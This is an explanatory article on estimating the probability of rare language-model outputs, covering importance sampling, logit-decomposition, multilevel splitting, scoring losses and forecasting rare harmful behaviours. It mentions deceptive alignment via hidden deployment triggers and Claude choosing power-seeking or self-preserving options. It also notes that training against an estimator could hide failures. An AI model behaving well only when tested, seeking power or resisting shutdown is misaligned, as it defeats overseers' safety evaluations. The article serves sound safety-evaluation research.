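To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For hexadecimal strings, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens. Each estimator could use about 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce a one-in-a-million token 0.07 times on average.

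### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs that are more likely to produce the target and then reweight them, as in the fixed-prompt case.

The simpler one changes the probability of each token at each position separately. It draws a batch of 256 inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much the target's logit would rise, on average, if a given token v stood at position i. With this score s(i, v), the new probabilities are

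q(i, v) ∝ p(i, v) × e^( s(i, v) / T )

where T controls how strongly the scores count. At T = 1, a token with a score of 3 becomes about 20 times likelier relative to one with a score of 0. The method draws the next batch from the new distribution, updates the scores and repeats this 256 times.

Suppose the target appears only when two particular tokens are at two particular positions, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The true probability is then one in a million. If the method raises both probabilities to 0.2, 4 percent of its inputs produce the target, each with a weight of (0.001/0.2)², or 0.000025. The estimate is 0.04 × 0.000025, which is still one in a million. The method has more trouble if the target appears whenever the last two tokens are identical. No single token then makes the target more likely on average, so the scores are little help in choosing which tokens to make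 more likely.

The second estimator handles such combinations by scoring the whole input. It draws from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^( z(t) / T )

by taking a random walk. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q (the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm). After discarding the start of the walk, it computes

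estimate = Σ e^( −z(t)/T ) over visited inputs that produce t / Σ e^( −z(t)/T ) over all visited inputs

This ratio approaches the true value as the walk gets longer, but it has some bias when the walk is finite. Wu and Hilton found that most of the error came from other sources.

### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two estimators never need an input that produces the target. The cruder one records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on random inputs, and fits a normal curve to the gaps. If the target is 12 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be six standard deviations above its average to win. A normal curve gives this a probability of about one in a billion. (The version in the benchmark has a few extra constants fitted to the true probabilities.)

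The more ambitious method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the final vector of 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits. It has five steps:

1. Record this vector for 65,536 random inputs.
2. Rescale the vectors so that all directions have the same spread and are uncorrelated, which is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest step from the average vector to one that would make the target the top token.
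4. Split every recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine each part with each remainder, including those from other inputs, and compute the share of combinations in which the target wins.

This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The software doesn't have to check each one, because for any given remainder, the winning values along the chosen direction form a single interval.

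The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. In an idealized case with an even split, the method needs about 1/√P inputs to detect an event of probability P, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If one part counts twice as much as the other, it needs about 100,000. If only one part matters, recombining them doesn't help, and the method needs a billion inputs, the same as plain sampling.

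The method also assumes the two parts are independent. Suppose the model outputs the target when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 1,000. The method would estimate the probability of the target as one in a million. But if half of the inputs with a large first part also have a large second part, the true probability is one in 2,000, 500 times the estimate. Whitening removes correlation across the inputs as a whole, but extreme values can still be linked.

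### What the comparison found

Wu and Hilton reported squared errors in log probability alongside their main measure. The table converts these errors into factors, where 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to logit gaps | 11 | 12 | 12 |
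| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. The random walk overtook the simpler method as the models got larger, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions between input tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved only up to a point when given many more inputs and remained worse than importance sampling, so its main problem was the independence assumption rather than a shortage of data.

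The comparison isn't quite even. Importance sampling also needs gradients, which take extra computation, and a separate run for each target, whereas Quadratic Logit Decomposition reuses the same vectors for all targets. On the other hand, later researchers found that a bug in its public code had made its results worse.

In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to speed up the random walk by using a quick gradient-based test to discard poor replacement tokens before running the model on them. This cut the running time by 16.4 percent on the one-layer model, with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, however, the estimates from both the original and the faster version were far from the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues suspect that the walk rarely reaches the event within 65,536 calls. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards,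 so this result is discouraging for the method that had looked best as models grew.

### Why look for a method that needs no examples

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be much harder than estimating how common they are. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the outputs behave as if they were random, so we can estimate that each has a probability of about one in 2²⁵⁶.

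A model could pose a similar problem if it misbehaved only after some signal that it can recognize but testers can't guess. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of this work, mentions deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly once deployed. Wu and Hilton suggest defining an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output under it. Importance sampling would fail if nobody could find the signal.

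Developers could also train a model to make the estimated probability smaller. With importance sampling, this is adversarial training: searching for inputs that cause failures and training on them. A method that extrapolates from activations could reduce even failures that nobody has found. But a lower estimate would be reassuring only if the estimator stayed accurate during training. Training against Quadratic Logit Decomposition might lower the estimate by breaking the method's independence assumption, without making the failure less common.

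### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, as Eshra and colleagues did with prompts. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 inputs, keeps the best 100 at each threshold and refills the set with varied copies of them. If the sixth threshold is the event itself, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If the 1,000 members of each set were independent, the relative error would be about

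√( 6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.23

Plain sampling would need about 18 million inputs to be as precise. The saving is smaller in practice because the varied copies still resemble one another and each takes many small changes to produce.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests a related method on answers to a fixed prompt. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply it to activations, using the benchmark of Wu and Hilton. Their score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score is at least zero. They start with 2,000 activations and keep the highest-scoring 40 percent at each level, so a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 levels.

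Activations are easier to vary than text because they can change by small amounts in any direction. But without a rule for how likely each activation is, the copies could drift to values that no input produces. Parulekar and Liu fit a probability distribution to the activations from 65,536 random inputs and use it to accept or reject changes.

Ideal multilevel splitting is unbiased for the distribution it samples from, which here is the fitted distribution. If the real activations are distributed differently, the estimate is biased however long the software runs. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any input. The version for prompts, by contrast, gives the researcher actual prompts to check.

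The choice of distribution matters most for extreme values. Parulekar and Liu treat each of the 512 whitened numbers as independent and give it a Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but has heavier tails. With their default distribution, the probability of a value of six or more is about one in 1,100, compared with about one in a billion for a normal distribution.

A test of this effect used twelve target tokens for hexadecimal strings, the hardest distribution. One estimate was at least a thousand times too low with the default curve, compared with eleven with a normal curve. No estimate was that far off with a curve whose tails were heavier than the default's, or with a version in which the numbers tend to be extreme together. On two other distributions, the choice of curve made little difference. The best choice of tail can therefore vary with the kind of input,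 and a researcher who doesn't know the true probability has no direct way to check that choice.

Repeating the estimate wouldn't reveal the problem, because the software consistently computed a tail probability for the wrong distribution. In five runs per token, the estimates typically varied by no more than about 25 percent, whereas the errors differed between tokens by typical factors of five to more than a thousand, depending on the model and the inputs.

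### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu got a very different ranking from that of Wu and Hilton, and much of the difference comes from how they scored the estimates. Wu and Hilton's main measure was the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For estimates 1,000 times too low or too high, the losses are 992 and 5.9, respectively. This asymmetry suits a safety test in which missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

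The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling gives zero whenever it fails to find the target. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate E with a × Eᶜ + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c for each method to fit the true probabilities. An estimate of zero then becomes b, a small positive number. Nobody could make this adjustment in a real safety test, because the true probabilities are unknown.

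Parulekar and Liu instead score the raw outputs with a loss that stays finite at zero. The parameter α controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same whether an estimate is too high or too low by a given factor. At α = 2, it is close to Itakura–Saito. They also fixed the bug in Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The table shows average losses, where lower is better.

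| Method | α = 1.5: one layer | Two layers | Four layers | α = 2: one layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

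When the score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting does best on two models and roughly ties on the third. When it penalizes underestimates more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does best on all three because it tends to estimate too high. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer that bias, while one deciding which of many possible failures to investigate would probably want the more accurate estimates.

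Importance sampling scores very poorly here mainly because it often gives estimates of zero. At α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. These losses depend on a small constant that keeps them finite, and Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling's losses fell steeply when they made the constant larger. The poor scores show that the method often finds nothing, but they reveal little about how accurate it is when it finds something. In practice, a researcher would report a zero as "no failure found" rather than as a probability of zero.

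The ground-truth probabilities are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a relative error of 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting was no longer consistently ahead at α = 1.5. It did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on tokens that had appeared fewer than 2,000 times, but worse on more common tokens in the two larger models. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token.

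### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Deployed models usually sample their answers, so the risk depends on the sampling as well as the input. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test queries to predict the risk from the worst query in a much larger set.

They first measure each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. They convert it into a score

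ψ = −ln( −ln p )

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln( share of queries with a score above ψ ) = aψ + b

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the largest of a growing number of draws follows a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on a log scale. Jones and colleagues have no proof that this holds for elicitation probabilities. They argue by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, and then test the forecasts.

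The line implies that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a probability of e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 percent. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent, for 10,000 queries and e⁻²·⁵, or 8 percent, for 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no harmful output.

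For the main test, a Claude model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers then measured the probability that each of four models would answer with a specific sentence containing the dangerous fact. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 deployment queries, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of set sizes, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries.

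But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Most forecasts were useful, but some were far off, and a developer with a single test set wouldn't know which kind they had.

The probability of one exact sentence is also an incomplete measure of danger, because a model can state the same fact in many other ways. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and checked them for a key word. They forecast the highest probability of the key word across up to 10,000 deployment queries. When a deployment query had a probability above 0.5 but no test query did, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75 percent of cases. The average error in the probability was 0.12 or 0.17 (the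 paper gives both figures), compared with 0.29 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query.

They also wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in cases where no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely one. That was only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

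These forecasts all assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same source. Attackers break this assumption when they change their wording after a failed attempt. Even if the source stays the same, a rare type of query can make a forecast too low. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95 percent chance of containing no such query, and the ten highest scores would then come from ordinary queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about five that use the trick.

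The later forecast by Angell and colleagues covered a set only 2.3 times as large as the test set, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for sets up to 900 times as large. Angell and colleagues also used the measured risks directly instead of extending a line, so their method can't predict a query riskier than the riskiest one in the test.

### What these methods need from the logits

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, a tool that shows only the top token is enough to recognize when the target token ranks first, but not to estimate the probability that it will. That estimate requires knowing how close the target came to ranking first on all the inputs where it didn't.

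A target token that is the model's top output on one input in a million will usually rank far down on the others, so a list of the 20 or 50 most likely tokens would seldom include it. The normal-curve method then couldn't measure the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Splitting would fail at the first threshold, because every input with an unlisted target would get the same score, leaving no best 40 percent to keep. Importance sampling needs the target's logit whatever its rank, because it takes that logit's gradient.

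The fixed-sentence forecasts of Jones and colleagues have the same requirement. On a query that the model would normally refuse, the first token of a helpful answer may well be unlisted, and a placeholder such as −9999 would make the whole sentence's probability effectively zero. If this happens on most queries, there may not be ten valid scores to fit. The test that looked for a key word in sampled answers avoids this problem, but it requires hundreds of samples per query.

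### From single tokens to harmful answers

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token events are unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could block it. The harmful behaviour that matters usually takes a long answer or a series of actions. In the benchmark, the event depends on one vector at one position, whereas a long answer depends on a different vector for every token. Neither Quadratic Logit Decomposition nor splitting on activations has a version for multi-token outputs.

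The inputs are just as artificial. Their tokens are independent, so most inputs are gibberish. The simpler importance-sampling method relies on this independence. In real prompts, each word depends on the others, and a harmful request is rare because of what it means as a whole. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second model, which would make them more natural but require changes to the estimators.

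Estimates are also harder to check on larger models. The benchmark needed about 100 billion model runs to measure its true probabilities, which was feasible only because the models were small and each run produced a single token. The same measurement would be infeasible for a frontier model that writes long answers. Parulekar and Liu say it is untested whether their method's errors, or the distribution they fit, would look the same at modern scale.

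Wu and Hilton propose a way to turn a long answer into a single-token event. A second model, the judge, is asked whether the answer contains, say, buggy code, and the event is that its reply ends in "YES". If both models always choose their most likely token, the pair behaves like one large model with a one-word output. Splitting over prompts could use the judge's logit for "YES" as its score, if the software returns this logit even when "NO" is nearly certain. The gradient-based methods would have more difficulty because the judge receives the answer as discrete tokens, and a small change to the prompt often leaves all of them unchanged.
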